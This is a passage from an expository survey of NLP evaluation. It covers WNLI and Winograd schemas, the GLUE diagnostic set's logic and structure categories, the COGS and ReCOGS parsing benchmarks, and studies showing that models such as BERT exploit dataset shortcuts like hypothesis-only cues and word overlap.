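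Grading each sentence separately can also hide a model's ability to resolve the pronoun. Suppose a model gives "The trophy is too large" a probability of 0.4 and "The suitcase is too large" a probability of 0.2. It would choose correctly if it had to pick one, but with the usual cutoff of 0.5 it rejects both and gets one wrong. CoLA also grades sentences one at a time, so it can mark down a model that can tell which sentence of a pair is better. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that scores on WNLI are not systematically related to scores on the unconverted schemas.

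The data has another problem, which the GLUE paper calls a quirk. Some development examples have the same hypothesis as a training example but the opposite label. This can happen when the word that differs between two versions of a sentence is outside the part that becomes the hypothesis. In one schema, Alice tries to stop her daughter from chatting at a party, and people wonder why "she" is behaving so strangely. Here "she" is Alice, but if the daughter is barking instead of chatting, "she" is the daughter. The hypothesis "Alice was behaving so strangely" is the same in both cases, so a model that has memorized it with the label "entailment" from one version will be wrong about the other.

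The baselines that Wang and colleagues trained jointly on all the tasks scored between 9.9% and 32.4% on the development set. Random guessing between two answers would score about 50%, and reversing every answer of the worst baseline would have given 90.1%. Of the other 11 baselines, seven scored exactly 56.3%, which suggests that each gave the same answer to every example.

None of the baselines did better on the test set than always guessing the more common label. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced the models' predictions with that guess, so all 17 have the same score of 65.1%. *SuperGLUE* (2019) reports that many later teams also submitted that guess.

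Some researchers concluded that WNLI was broken. Nangia and Bowman disagreed in *Human vs. Muppet* (2019) because people scored 95.9% on it, higher than on most other GLUE tasks. Bad test labels therefore can't explain the models' failure, but the format or the small training set could, since people didn't have to learn the task from a few hundred examples. Researchers now normally leave WNLI out anyway. *Efficient Distributed Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2025) calls this standard practice and gives the reversed labels as the reason.

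### Ranking the referents

Kocijan, Creţu and colleagues (2019) built the first model to beat the constant guess by turning the entailment examples back into pronoun resolution. In *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for the Winograd Schema Challenge*, they located each hypothesis inside its premise to identify the pronoun, then hid the pronoun and had BERT estimate how likely each noun in the sentence was to fill the gap. They answered "entailment" only if the noun in the hypothesis was the most likely.

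Without further training, BERT scored 65.8% on WNLI, one test item more than always guessing the more common label. It was then trained on two more datasets: 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences, each with a repeated noun hidden, and Rahman and Ng's pronoun problems, which White and colleagues had converted into entailment pairs. Training on either dataset alone raised the score to between 71% and 72%, and training on both raised it to 74.7%.

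The training also compared the candidates with each other. For a sentence *s* with correct candidate *c*₁ and wrong candidate *c*₂, the error to be minimized was

*L* = −log P(*c*₁ | *s*) + α · max(0, log P(*c*₂ | *s*) − log P(*c*₁ | *s*) + β).

The first term is small when the correct candidate is probable. The second is zero if the correct candidate's log-probability exceeds the wrong one's by at least β, and otherwise grows with the shortfall. Kocijan, Creţu and colleagues set α to 20 and β to 0.2. If the correct candidate's log-probability is −2 and the wrong one's is −3, the second term is zero and *L* is 2. If the wrong one's rises to −1.9, the second term is 20 × 0.3 = 6 and *L* is 8.

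They also tested whether training on matched versions of each problem matters. They trained one model on half of Rahman and Ng's problems, keeping both versions of each, and another on an equally large half with only one version of each. On 273 of the original Winograd sentences, the first model scored 70.3% and the second 66.3%. The difference is only 11 sentences, but it is in the direction one would expect if the contrast between versions teaches a model to attend to the changed word.

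RoBERTa then reached 89.0% on the WNLI test set without training on extra pronoun problems. Its developers found the entailment format hard to work with, so they used a version of the data that marks the pronoun and its referent, and applied the same kind of ranking. *RoBERTa* notes that this method can use only the examples with a correct referent, which make up less than half of the training set. XLNet scored 90.4% around the same time. *FreeLB* (2019), which describes another way of training such models, states that a high WNLI score requires these extra tricks.

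### How much the format mattered

RoBERTa differed from the 2018 baselines in both pretraining and task format. *Precise Task Formalization Matters in Winograd Schema Evaluations* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2020) separated the two by keeping the model fixed and changing the format. It used SuperGLUE's version of the schemas, in which the model decides whether a marked pronoun refers to a marked noun instead of judging entailment.

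RoBERTa got 67% of the test examples right when it judged a sentence with one candidate filled in, much as in WNLI, and 86% when it ranked the candidates for a hidden pronoun. A third model, trained like the first but allowed to compare candidates at test time, also got 86%. The size of the gain from comparison alone is uncertain, because the paper's text gives it as 6 points, and comparison alone did not help on WinoGrande, a larger collection of crowdsourced schemas. The test set also has only 146 examples, and scores varied a lot between training runs. Still, Liu, Huang and colleagues found that changing from SuperGLUE's format to the best ranking format raised validation accuracy by 21.1 points for RoBERTa and 10.5 for BERT.

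A ranking score can also make a model look better than it is. In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) gave a point only when a model got both versions of a schema right, which lowers the chance score from 50% to 25%. With this scoring, a RoBERTa model trained on WinoGrande fell from 89.71% to 79.41% on the original Winograd schemas. There were 136 schemas, so it got 28 of the 272 sentences wrong and failed 28 schemas. It therefore got exactly one version wrong in each schema it failed, which means it picked the same referent both times despite the changed word.

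Elazar and colleagues also deleted both candidates from the sentences, leaving fragments like "doesn't fit into because it is too large". The model still got both versions right for 40.35% of the schemas. People presumably couldn't answer from these fragments, so either some of the schemas contain cues that their writers missed, or the model had seen some of the schemas during pretraining.

Finally, Elazar and colleagues tested models that had no training on schemas, by replacing the pronoun with its referent and having the model choose between words such as "large" and "small". On WinoGrande, none of the six models reached 25% under the strict scoring. The best got 57.61% on the original schemas, but Elazar and colleagues gave this result less weight because they had found cues in those schemas. They concluded that models trained on schemas had gained most of their ability at the task from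 that training. They also mention another possible explanation, that WinoGrande's sentences are less natural and models first have to adapt to them.

Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, who include two of the challenge's original organizers, now accept that a program can solve Winograd schemas without having general common sense. WNLI's format probably obscured some of BERT's ability, since BERT got 61.9% on the original schemas by ranking candidates before any extra training. The BiLSTM baselines may have had little ability at the task. The format doesn't fully explain the later success, because RoBERTa beat BERT when both ranked candidates in the same way.

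## Sentence structure and logic in the diagnostic set

GLUE tests sentence structure indirectly, through pairs of sentences whose label depends on it. None of its nine tasks requires a model to produce a parse, an analysis of how the words in a sentence fit together. In Bowman's slides, "I ate pizza with olives" entails "I ate olives", but "I ate pizza with some friends" does not entail "I ate some friends". Although the premises look alike, "with olives" describes the pizza and "with some friends" describes the eating.

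A model that labels both pairs correctly may have identified what each "with" phrase modifies. It may instead rely on the fact, which human readers also use, that people eat olives and don't eat their friends. Correct labels are therefore only indirect evidence that the model has analyzed the sentences.

Both pairs come from the diagnostic set, which contains most of GLUE's deliberate tests of structure and logic.

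### How the set was built

Wang and colleagues based their list of phenomena roughly on FraCaS, a collection of inference problems that Robin Cooper and colleagues published in 1996. *Survey of NLU Benchmarks Diagnosing Linguistic Phenomena* (2025) counts 346 problems in FraCaS. The largest groups concern quantifiers such as "every" and "most" (80 problems), time (75), and ellipsis, where a sentence leaves words out (55). FraCaS was meant to test linguistic theories, so its examples are few and uniform. Wang and colleagues wanted more natural text, so they started from sentences in news stories, Reddit posts, Wikipedia and academic papers.

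Each pair in the diagnostic set came from a sentence that could illustrate a particular phenomenon, edited in two different ways. The edits were kept small so that the two sentences would share most of their words and structure. Each pair was then labeled twice, with each sentence in turn as the premise, which gave about 1,100 examples from 550 pairs.

One pair consists of "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" and "I have never seen a hummingbird". The first doesn't entail the second, because the speaker may have seen hummingbirds in flight. The second does entail the first, since someone who has never seen a hummingbird hasn't seen one sitting still. The word overlap is the same in both directions, so a model that measures only overlap will give the same answer both times and get one wrong.

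Each example has one or more tags from a list of 33 phenomena in four categories:

| Category | Examples | Some of the phenomena | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical semantics | 368 | word meanings, names, verbs that imply their complement | "I barely finished" entails "I finished", but "I almost finished" contradicts it |
| Predicate-argument structure | 424 | prepositional phrases, passives, relative clauses, pronouns | "Jake broke the vase" entails "The vase broke" but not "Jake broke" |
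| Logic | 364 | negation, "or", "if", quantifiers, numbers, time | "Mary left before John entered" entails "John entered after Mary left" |
| Knowledge | 284 | common sense, facts about the world | "There are amazing hikes around Mt. Fuji" entails that there are some in Japan |

The counts add up to 1,440 because some examples belong to more than one category.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the labels could be predicted from the hypotheses alone, as they often can in crowdsourced data. They trained one simple classifier on only the hypotheses from SNLI and another on only those from MNLI. On the diagnostic set, the two classifiers got 32.7% and 36.4% right, close to the 33.3% expected from random guessing among three labels. Patterns in the hypotheses that crowd workers wrote for SNLI and MNLI are therefore little or no help in predicting the labels in this set. The test can't rule out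 cues peculiar to the diagnostic set, because neither classifier was trained on it.

### The R₃ score

The labels are unevenly distributed, with 42% entailment, 35% neutral and 23% contradiction, so Wang and colleagues score the set with R₃, a three-label version of CoLA's metric, the Matthews correlation. R₃ compares the number of right answers with the number a model would get by assigning the same mix of labels at random. A negative score means the model does worse than random guessing, usually because it repeats the same kind of mistake.

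R₃ can be roughly converted to accuracy if we assume that a model predicts the three labels in their true proportions. Random guessing would then be right 0.42² + 0.35² + 0.23² ≈ 35% of the time, and R₃ would be the fraction of the remaining 65 percentage points that the model gains. The best baseline scored 0.28, which corresponds to about 53% accuracy under this assumption.

Six researchers in natural language processing averaged 0.80, equivalent to about 87%, on a random sample of 100 examples. They agreed with each other fairly well (a kappa of 0.73). Because they knew what such examples usually test, this human baseline measures expert performance.

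### Three rules and their limits

Many of the logic examples depend on monotonicity, a rule about what happens when a word or phrase gives way to a more general or more specific one. Every happy pet squirrel is a pet squirrel, and every pet squirrel is a pet. (The appendix to the GLUE paper once states this chain backwards, with "pet" entailing "pet squirrel", though its example sentences are right.) Whether a sentence about pet squirrels entails one about pets, or one about happy pet squirrels, depends on the quantifier:

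| Premise | Number of pet squirrels | Does it entail the same sentence about pets? | Does it entail the same sentence about happy pet squirrels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| I have a pet squirrel. | at least 1 | yes | no, the squirrel may be unhappy |
| I have no pet squirrels. | 0 | no, I may have a cat | yes |
| I have exactly one pet squirrel. | 1 | no, I may also have a cat | no, the squirrel may be unhappy |

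Linguists call "a" upward monotone here because entailment runs from the specific term to the general one. "No" is downward monotone because it reverses that direction, and "exactly one" is non-monotone because entailment holds in neither direction.

For any nouns A and B, if every A is a B, then "I have no B" entails "I have no A", however rare the nouns are. To use this rule correctly, a model has to identify which part of the sentence it applies to. "All" is downward monotone in the noun, which can be made more specific, so "All dogs bark loudly" entails "All small dogs bark loudly". It is upward monotone in the verb phrase, which can be made more general, so the same sentence also entails "All dogs bark".

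The rule for intersective adjectives has more exceptions. Wang and colleagues give the example "He is a violinist and an old surgeon". If "old surgeon" means someone who belongs to both the set of old people and the set of surgeons, the inference takes three steps:

1. He is an old surgeon, so he is old.
2. He is a violinist.
3. He is therefore both old and a violinist, which makes him an old violinist.

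The same steps fail for "He is a violinist and a skilled surgeon". "Skilled" does not pick out a single set of people he belongs to, because he is skilled *as a surgeon* and may play the violin badly. If he is a "fake surgeon", it does not even follow that he is a surgeon.

"Old" is not an entirely secure example of an intersective adjective, because its meaning can depend on the noun. A gymnast of 35 is old for a gymnast, but "He is a lawyer and an old gymnast" does not entail "He is an old lawyer." Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the same word often has both intersective and non-intersective uses, so they classify the phenomenon under sentence structure instead of word meaning. Weissweiler and colleagues add that green tea is more yellow than green. A reader therefore has to understand the phrase before knowing whether the rule applies to it.

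Wang and colleagues themselves give a conditional that breaks the logical rule. In elementary logic, "If P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. It is therefore true whenever P is false, even if Q is also false, so it doesn't entail Q. Another of their examples fits this rule, since "If both apply, they are essentially impossible" doesn't entail "They are essentially impossible".

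Another example is "If you think about it, it's the perfect reverse psychology tactic". GLUE treats this as entailing "It's the perfect reverse psychology tactic", which is surely right. The "if" clause comments on the claim rather than setting a condition for its truth, so the writer isn't suggesting that the tactic would be worse if nobody thought about it. The "if" clause in "If you're hungry, there's soup in the fridge" works the same way.

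The two conditionals have the same form but opposite labels. A system that applied the textbook rule to every "if" would get the second one wrong. Getting both right requires inferring why the writer included the "if" clause, which is closer to the reader's judgment behind RTE than to logical consequence. So some labels in the "Logic" category depend on how people use language.

### What the baselines got wrong

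Wang and colleagues ran each baseline's MNLI classifier on the diagnostic set with no further training. The separately trained BiLSTM with attention and ELMo did best, scoring 28 overall (all scores are multiplied by 100). It scored 35 on predicate-argument structure, 30 on lexical semantics, 23 on logic and 14 on knowledge.

The jointly trained version of the same design had the highest average on the nine tasks but scored only 22 here. Joint training lowered the score for most designs, and Wang and colleagues suspect that learning the other tasks interfered with learning MNLI. A higher GLUE average therefore came with worse results on the phenomena they thought a robust model should handle.

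They published separate scores for six of the 33 phenomena:

| Phenomenon | An inference of this kind | Best overall baseline | Range for all 17 baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal quantification | "All parakeets have two wings" entails "My parakeet has two wings" | 85 | 3 to 85 |
| Negation inside a word | "affordable" contradicts "unaffordable" | 20 | 0 to 60 |
| Double negation | "not impossible to navigate" entails "possible to navigate" | 42 | −20 to 42 |
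| Coreference | "she" and a name refer to the same person | 33 | 15 to 40 |
| Downward monotonicity | "no pets" entails "no pet squirrels" | −3 | −11 to 12 |
| Restrictivity | "all of my homework due today" does not entail "all of my homework" | −26 | −36 to 9 |

Universal quantification was easy because the word "all" often indicated the answer. In one pair, the first sentence offers sympathy to "all those affected by this accident" and the second to "a victim who was affected". The first entails the second but not the other way round. A model could get both directions right by answering "entailment" when "all" is in the premise and "neutral" when it is in the hypothesis, without working out whom "all" refers to. Only the baseline that averages word vectors scored badly, at 3, perhaps because one word makes little difference to an average.

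Downward monotonicity was hard for a related reason. Wang and colleagues examined the predictions and found that models treated deleted words and more general terms as signs of entailment even after a word like "no", where the direction of entailment reverses. This shortcut fails on "She never bought a red bicycle", which does not entail "She never bought a bicycle".

Restrictivity exposes a similar weakness. A restrictive modifier identifies which things the sentence is about. Removing "due today" from "I finished all of my homework due today" leaves a broader claim that may be false. But taking "pesky" out of "I got rid of all those pesky bedbugs" leaves a sentence that does follow, because the word just expresses annoyance at all of them. Only one of the 17 baselines scored above zero on restrictivity.

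These detailed scores are probably based on few examples. Eight of the 17 baselines have the same restrictivity score, −15, which would be unlikely if the category were large. A ten-point difference between two models on one phenomenon may come from a handful of answers.

### Later models and SuperGLUE

By July 2019, the best GLUE system scored 88.4 on the nine tasks, above the estimated human score of 87.1. *SuperGLUE* reports that scores on the diagnostic set had reached only 0.42, about half the human score of 0.80. Double negation had become easier for models, but restrictivity remained hard. *SuperGLUE* describes the examples of disjunction (sentences with "or") and downward monotonicity as adversarial, since some models scored below chance on them.

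This was some of the clearest evidence at the time that a model could beat the human average on GLUE without matching people at inference. The comparison is imperfect because the human score of 87.1 comes from crowd workers and the 0.80 from researchers in the field.

SuperGLUE kept the diagnostic set but scored it differently. Because SuperGLUE doesn't include MNLI, the predictions come from a model's RTE classifier, which has only two labels, and the ordinary Matthews correlation replaces R₃. SuperGLUE also includes a new human baseline from crowd workers, who first practiced on RTE examples. Taking the majority answer of five workers on each of 100 examples gave 88% accuracy and a correlation of 77 on the hundred-point scale. The crowd workers did about as well as the six researchers had, though on an easier version with two labels.

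BERT scored 23 under the new rules, while a version trained on MNLI before RTE scored 38. The gap suggests that BERT's low score came partly from having too few labeled examples to learn the task, not only from gaps in its knowledge of English.

In his 2020 talk, Bowman said that T5, a larger pretrained model from Google, scored ten points below people on this set. He used this gap to argue that researchers "clearly haven't solved" language understanding, although T5 was close to human performance on SuperGLUE's main tasks. All these results are from 2018 to 2020 and don't show how the far stronger models of 2026 would perform.

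### What the scores are for

Wang and colleagues warn against treating the diagnostic set as another benchmark. They chose the examples by hand to illustrate particular phenomena, and inference problems have no natural distribution that the set could represent. Downward monotonicity, for instance, may be rare in the text a company wants to process, or it may matter in every sentence of a contract. Wang and colleagues therefore don't expect the overall score to predict how well a model will do in practice.

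Wang and colleagues also advise comparing different models on the same category, rather than one model's scores across categories. In the predicate-argument category, 49.3% of the examples are entailments and 13.7% are contradictions, compared with 35.4% and 26.9% in the logic category. A model's higher score on predicate-argument structure doesn't show that it understands structure better than logic, because the score could reflect the mix of labels or the difficulty of the sentences they happened to choose. Their human sample is too small to help, since 100 examples spread over 33 phenomena leave about three for each.

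### Is the list neutral between theories?

Wang and colleagues describe their categories as issues that linguists have often studied. They write that the categories are "not based on any particular linguistic theory", and accept that others might divide the examples differently.

This is fair for syntax. Linguists of almost every school agree that "I saw him" and "He was seen by me" describe the same event, though they disagree about how to explain it. An annotator can label the pair as an entailment without choosing between their explanations, or even deciding whether a sentence has a tree structure.

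The list is less neutral about meaning. Monotonicity, intersectivity and quantification come from formal semantics, which describes meanings with sets and logical operators. Researchers have traditionally modeled all 12 phenomena in the logic category with logic or mathematics. Idioms, irony, metaphor and fixed phrases like "think twice" have no categories of their own. A linguist who sees language as a network of constructions would probably have given them a large share of the list.

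The set also goes beyond formal semantics. More than a quarter of the examples involve world knowledge or common sense, for which FraCaS has no category, and the labels allow for exceptions like the conditional about the tactic. Although the choice of phenomena reflects a tradition that looks for rules, the labels mostly reflect how a careful reader would understand the sentence. A high score would be compatible with either view of how people reach that understanding.

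### Dependency parsing

Dependency parsing tests a system's analysis of sentence structure directly. The system links each word to the word it depends on and names the relation. The correct parse links "olives" to "pizza" in "I ate pizza with olives", but links "friends" to "ate" in "I ate pizza with friends".

Researchers usually score a parser by the share of words it links correctly. A parser that attached "olives" to "ate" would get the other four words right and score 80% on the sentence. An NLI model that made the same mistake might get no credit, or full credit if it chose the right label for another reason. Parsing scores therefore show more precisely what went wrong, but they can make a serious misreading look like a small error.

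Dependency parsing also requires everyone to accept one scheme of analysis. The usual choice is Universal Dependencies, which applies the same set of grammatical relations to all languages. Weissweiler and colleagues write that it became the default way to measure syntax in language models after a 2019 study found that BERT had some skill at it. They doubt that one set of relations fits every language, and they point out that annotators are inconsistent in how they treat unusual patterns such as "the more, the merrier". A model could interpret such a sentence correctly and still produce a different parse from the official one. NLI avoids this problem because its labels concern only what follows from the sentence.

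### COGS: from sentences to logical forms

Semantic parsing goes a step further by asking for a formal representation of what the sentence means. Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, used it to test whether models can understand new combinations of familiar parts. Their dataset pairs English sentences with logical forms such as this one:

A cat smiled → cat(*x*₁) AND smile.agent(*x*₂, *x*₁)

The formula means that there is a cat, *x*₁, and an event of smiling, *x*₂, and that the cat is the one smiling. The numbers are the positions of "cat" and "smiled" in the sentence, counting from zero. An answer is correct only if it matches the official formula exactly.

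Kim and Linzen generated the sentences with a grammar, which let them control exactly what the models saw. The training set has 24,155 examples with deliberate gaps, and a separate generalization set has 1,000 examples for each of 21 kinds of gap. Eighteen of these involve lexical generalization, where a familiar word appears in a familiar structure but the two were not combined in training. For example, "hedgehog" appears only as a subject in training but is an object in the generalization example "The baby liked the hedgehog".

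The other three kinds require structural generalization. In one, phrases like "on the plate" follow only objects in the training sentences, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate", but follow subjects in the test sentences, as in "The cake on the table burned". The other two involve deeper nesting of clauses ("Emma said that Noah knew that…") or of prepositional phrases ("the ball in the bottle on the table…"). Training sentences have up to two levels of nesting, and test sentences have between three and twelve.

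Kim and Linzen trained three kinds of network without pretraining. All of them got 96% to 99% right on new sentences like the training ones. On the generalization set, a Transformer (the type of network that BERT uses) averaged 35%, and two kinds of LSTM averaged 32% and 16%. Accuracy on structural generalization was at or near zero. Making the Transformer five times larger didn't help.

Some of the nested sentences would be too hard for people too. But Kim and Linzen note that people can understand three to five levels of nesting, and the models failed at those as well. Another limitation they point out is that COGS tests only whether a model extends a pattern, not whether it avoids extending it too far. Someone who has learned "Jane shipped John the cake" also has to learn that "Emma donated the museum the book" sounds wrong. COGS leaves out verbs like "donate", so a model that applied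 the pattern to every verb would not score any lower.

### How much was the format's fault?

Scores on COGS soon rose. *ReCOGS* (Wu, Manning and Potts, 2023) reports that Csordás and colleagues raised the Transformer's score from 35% to 81% by changing how it represents word positions and training it for longer. T5 reached 83%, and a specialized system by Zheng and Lapata reached 88%.

These totals are a weak measure of how well a model handles structure, because 18 of the 21 kinds of case are lexical. A model that solved all the lexical cases and failed every structural one would score 18 / 21, or about 86%. T5 got 97% on the lexical cases, but 0% on phrases after subjects, 0% on nested clauses and 9% on nested prepositional phrases. Zheng and Lapata's system got 0%, 25% and 35% on the same three, with some help from tuning on examples from the generalization set.

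Wu and colleagues argued that the logical forms caused much of the trouble. The formulas write each variable as three separate symbols, "x", "_" and a number, although only the number carries information. Removing the first two did not change the meaning of the sentences, but it raised a Transformer's accuracy from 62.4% to 81.1% on one lexical case, where the model has to interpret a name used as a grammatical object after seeing it only on its own in training.

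That edit didn't help much with structure. When Wu and colleagues joined training examples into longer ones and rewrote the formulas in equivalent ways, even simple models began to succeed on the structural cases. The original format requires a model to reproduce exact position numbers, and a longer or rearranged sentence puts unfamiliar numbers in its formula.

Kim and Linzen had considered this explanation and thought it insufficient. Only 0.5% of the errors on deep nesting had the right structure with the wrong numbers, while in 90.3% the model stopped too early. But a model that has never had to produce a formula that long would be expected to stop early. Wu and colleagues provide better evidence about the cause, because they changed the length and format and measured the effect. Their revised dataset, ReCOGS, was still very hard for the models of the time, so the format was not the whole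 problem.

Simplifying the formulas can also remove part of their meaning. Another research team had removed the variables and reported much higher scores. Wu and colleagues found that in this version the formula for "A zebra needs to walk" means that a zebra needs *a* zebra to walk, possibly a different one. The models scored better partly because they no longer had to track whether it was the same zebra.

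Others concluded that a model needs some built-in method of combining meanings, as the title of *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) states. Later results partly support this. In 2023, Lake and Baroni trained a network specifically to generalize to new combinations. It scored above 99% on COGS's lexical cases but 0% on the structural ones, according to *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in COGS/ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (2025).

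Because COGS has only three structural cases, in 2023 Li and colleagues built SLOG, which adds 17 more. The test sentences include relative clauses and questions with words like "what", neither of which appears in the training data. *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (2026) identifies AM-Parser as the strongest system on structural generalization in both datasets, with 70.8% on SLOG. AM-Parser uses a neural network to assign each word a type, then combines the types with hand-written rules. Its success shows that such rules help with this task, but not that a network would learn them from examples.

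COGS was still in use in 2026, when *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* used it to compare two ways of training a model. Weissweiler and colleagues object that the task is unlike natural language. But COGS can test how a model handles new combinations, which the diagnostic set can't, because its designers know exactly which combinations the training data leaves out. When a model has been trained on billions of words before GLUE, it is hard to tell whether a sentence structure is new to it.

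## Whether a right answer shows that a rule was learned

COGS requires a whole logical formula, so a model can hardly succeed by luck. A GLUE task usually requires one label out of two or three, and a model can arrive at the right one in many ways. Anyone who concludes from the labels that a model has learned a rule relies on an argument like this:

1. The correct labels follow a rule. For example, "X thanked Y" does not entail "Y thanked X", whoever X and Y are.
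2. The model predicts the labels of pairs that it did not see in training.
3. Nothing simpler than the rule predicts those labels as well.
4. Therefore, the model has learned the rule.

The labels do not always follow a regular rule. Swapping subject and object often breaks entailment, but "X married Y" entails "Y married X", and careful readers disagree about many MNLI pairs. Most of the relevant experiments, however, test the claim that nothing simpler than the rule would produce the right answers. A dataset may contain a shortcut that a particular model doesn't use, so the existence of a shortcut and a model's use of it need separate evidence.

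### Guessing the label from the hypothesis alone

An NLI label describes how two sentences relate, so one sentence alone should reveal little about the label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier to predict the label from the hypothesis alone, using only its words and pairs of neighboring words. The classifier got 67.0% right on SNLI, 53.9% on MNLI's matched set and 52.3% on the mismatched set. Always choosing the most common label would have scored about 35%.

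The clues came from how crowd workers wrote hypotheses for each label. To contradict a caption, they often used "nobody" or "never", or described someone as sleeping, which rules out almost any activity. To write a neutral hypothesis, they added a detail or a reason, and "because" appears in about 4% of MNLI's neutral hypotheses. For entailments, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal".

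SNLI's instructions probably encouraged some of this. They gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of an entailment for a caption about two dogs in a field, and both "animals" and "outdoors" became typical of entailments. The word "cat" was a clue to contradiction, probably because so many of the photographs showed dogs.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a similar test on ten datasets with a neural network that read only the hypothesis. On six of them, the network did better than always guessing the most common label, scoring 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on MNLI. It scored 86.6% on the event-role pairs that White and colleagues had converted into entailment format. White and colleagues' network had scored 80.6% on those pairs when it read both sentences, so its score was not evidence that it had compared them.

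Some of this may be knowledge rather than a trick. One hypothesis in that dataset is "The judge was aware of the dismissing", and judges are normally aware of what they dismiss. Poliak and colleagues accept that such knowledge could count as part of understanding language, although it isn't what an inference task should measure.

Gururangan and colleagues tested whether three models that read both sentences used the clues. They divided each test set into "easy" pairs, which their classifier had labeled correctly, and "hard" pairs, which it had not. The best model, DIIN, correctly labeled 87.6% of the easy pairs in MNLI's matched set but only 64.1% of the hard ones.

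Gururangan and colleagues concluded that most of the models' success came from easy pairs and that the field had overestimated its progress. The gap supports the second conclusion better than the first. About 61% of DIIN's correct answers were on easy pairs, but those pairs made up 54% of the test set. On the hard pairs, where the clues point to a wrong label, DIIN was still right almost two thirds of the time, so it must have learned something from the premises. The clues in easy pairs may also reflect real relations between words, such as the fact that a dog is an animal.

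Pretrained models may depend less on these clues. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) reports tests on MNLI's development set with the premises deleted. The accuracy of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet fell to between 35% and 36%, the level a model would reach by always giving the same answer. One BiLSTM model still scored 45%. But the three pretrained models had trained only on complete pairs, so BERT, for example, could give every hypothesis without a premise the same label and still be swayed by "never" when a premise is present.

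Removing the clues from a dataset is difficult. If researchers deleted every contradiction containing "no", the word would become a sign of the other two labels. *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (2020) reports on several other ways of collecting pairs. Classifiers that saw only the hypothesis did worse on the new data, but the paper notes that the data may have been of lower quality. Such classifiers did no better than chance on ANLI, a dataset whose writers tried to fool a model, though the small training sets make this result uncertain. In GLUE's own check of its diagnostic set, accuracy from the hypothesis alone was also near chance.

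### Three shortcuts that compare the sentences

Some shortcuts depend on both sentences, such as answering "entailment" when they share many words, so a hypothesis-only classifier can't detect them. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced the HANS dataset to test for three shortcuts of this kind. In every HANS pair, all the words of the hypothesis also appear in the premise.

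| Shortcut | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow | BERT's accuracy where the shortcut works | BERT's accuracy where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap: accept any hypothesis made of the premise's words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence: accept any unbroken run of the premise's words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 99% | 4% |
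| Constituent: accept any complete phrase or clause of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 98% | 16% |

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen wrote 30 templates and generated 1,000 pairs from each. For half of the templates, the shortcut gives the right label. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in either order, so a model can't reject a hypothesis just because it is implausible, as "the book read the student" would be. To be fair to models trained on MNLI, they used only verbs that appear in the relevant patterns at least 50 times in its training data.

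BERT scored 84% on MNLI but answered "entailment" to nearly everything in HANS. Since HANS has only two labels, random guessing would get about half of the pairs right. BERT's scores of 4% and 16% on pairs where "entailment" was the wrong answer therefore indicate a consistent wrong strategy. When the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object, as in "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators", BERT was wrong every time. Three older types of model did no better overall.

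BERT's MNLI training data contains few counterexamples to the shortcut of predicting entailment whenever all the hypothesis's words come from the premise. It has 2,158 such pairs labeled as entailment and only 261 with another label. Of those 261, 133 have a negation only in the premise, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a model could classify them correctly with a second shortcut based on negation. If the matched development set has the same proportion of counterexamples, it contains about seven among its 9,815 pairs, and a model that got all of them wrong would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy.

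Pairs with complete word overlap make up only about 0.6% of MNLI's training data, so getting those right can't account for BERT's 84% score on MNLI. BERT may also have treated high but incomplete overlap as a sign of entailment, but HANS doesn't measure how often it did.

### Was it the data or the model?

BERT could have failed because it couldn't represent who did what to whom, or because training on MNLI didn't teach it to use that information. The second explanation fits better with Yoav Goldberg's earlier finding that BERT was good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires finding the subject.

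McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen tested this by adding 30,000 pairs like those in HANS to the training data, an increase of about 8%. BERT then scored close to 100% on every part of HANS, and its MNLI score did not fall.

BERT might have memorized the templates, so they repeated the experiment with some templates left out. BERT got every subject-object exchange right without having trained on any, but it failed completely with passive sentences. If the added training pairs included only passives that entailed the hypothesis, BERT labeled all the other passives "entailment" too. If they included only passives that didn't, it made the opposite mistake. It had apparently replaced the old shortcut with a new one, that passive premises go with one label. Its success when trained on both kinds shows that it could tell them apart, but only when the training pairs included both.

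People also take shortcuts. In an experiment by Kiel Christianson and colleagues, some people who read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" answered that Jerry had played the violin. An occasional failure like this doesn't prove that someone lacks a rule of English grammar, because many competent readers make such mistakes.

Crowd workers scored 76% on a sample of HANS, well below the 92% that Nangia and Bowman had measured on MNLI. The 76% excludes the 105 of 200 participants who failed at least one very simple control question. Three linguists averaged 97%. The crowd workers did about equally well where the shortcuts work (75%) and where they fail (77%), but almost all of BERT's errors came where the shortcuts fail. The human results therefore show that some HANS sentences are hard for people, but BERT's pattern of errors still differs from theirs.

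### One hundred copies of BERT

The HANS paper tested one fine-tuned copy of BERT. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of the same pretrained model on MNLI. The copies differed only in the random starting weights of the small classifier and in the order of the training examples.

All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's matched development set. They also mostly made the same mistakes. On average, two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs, and all 100 mislabeled the same 526 of the 9,815 pairs. A researcher with only these results would probably assume that the copies had learned the same thing.

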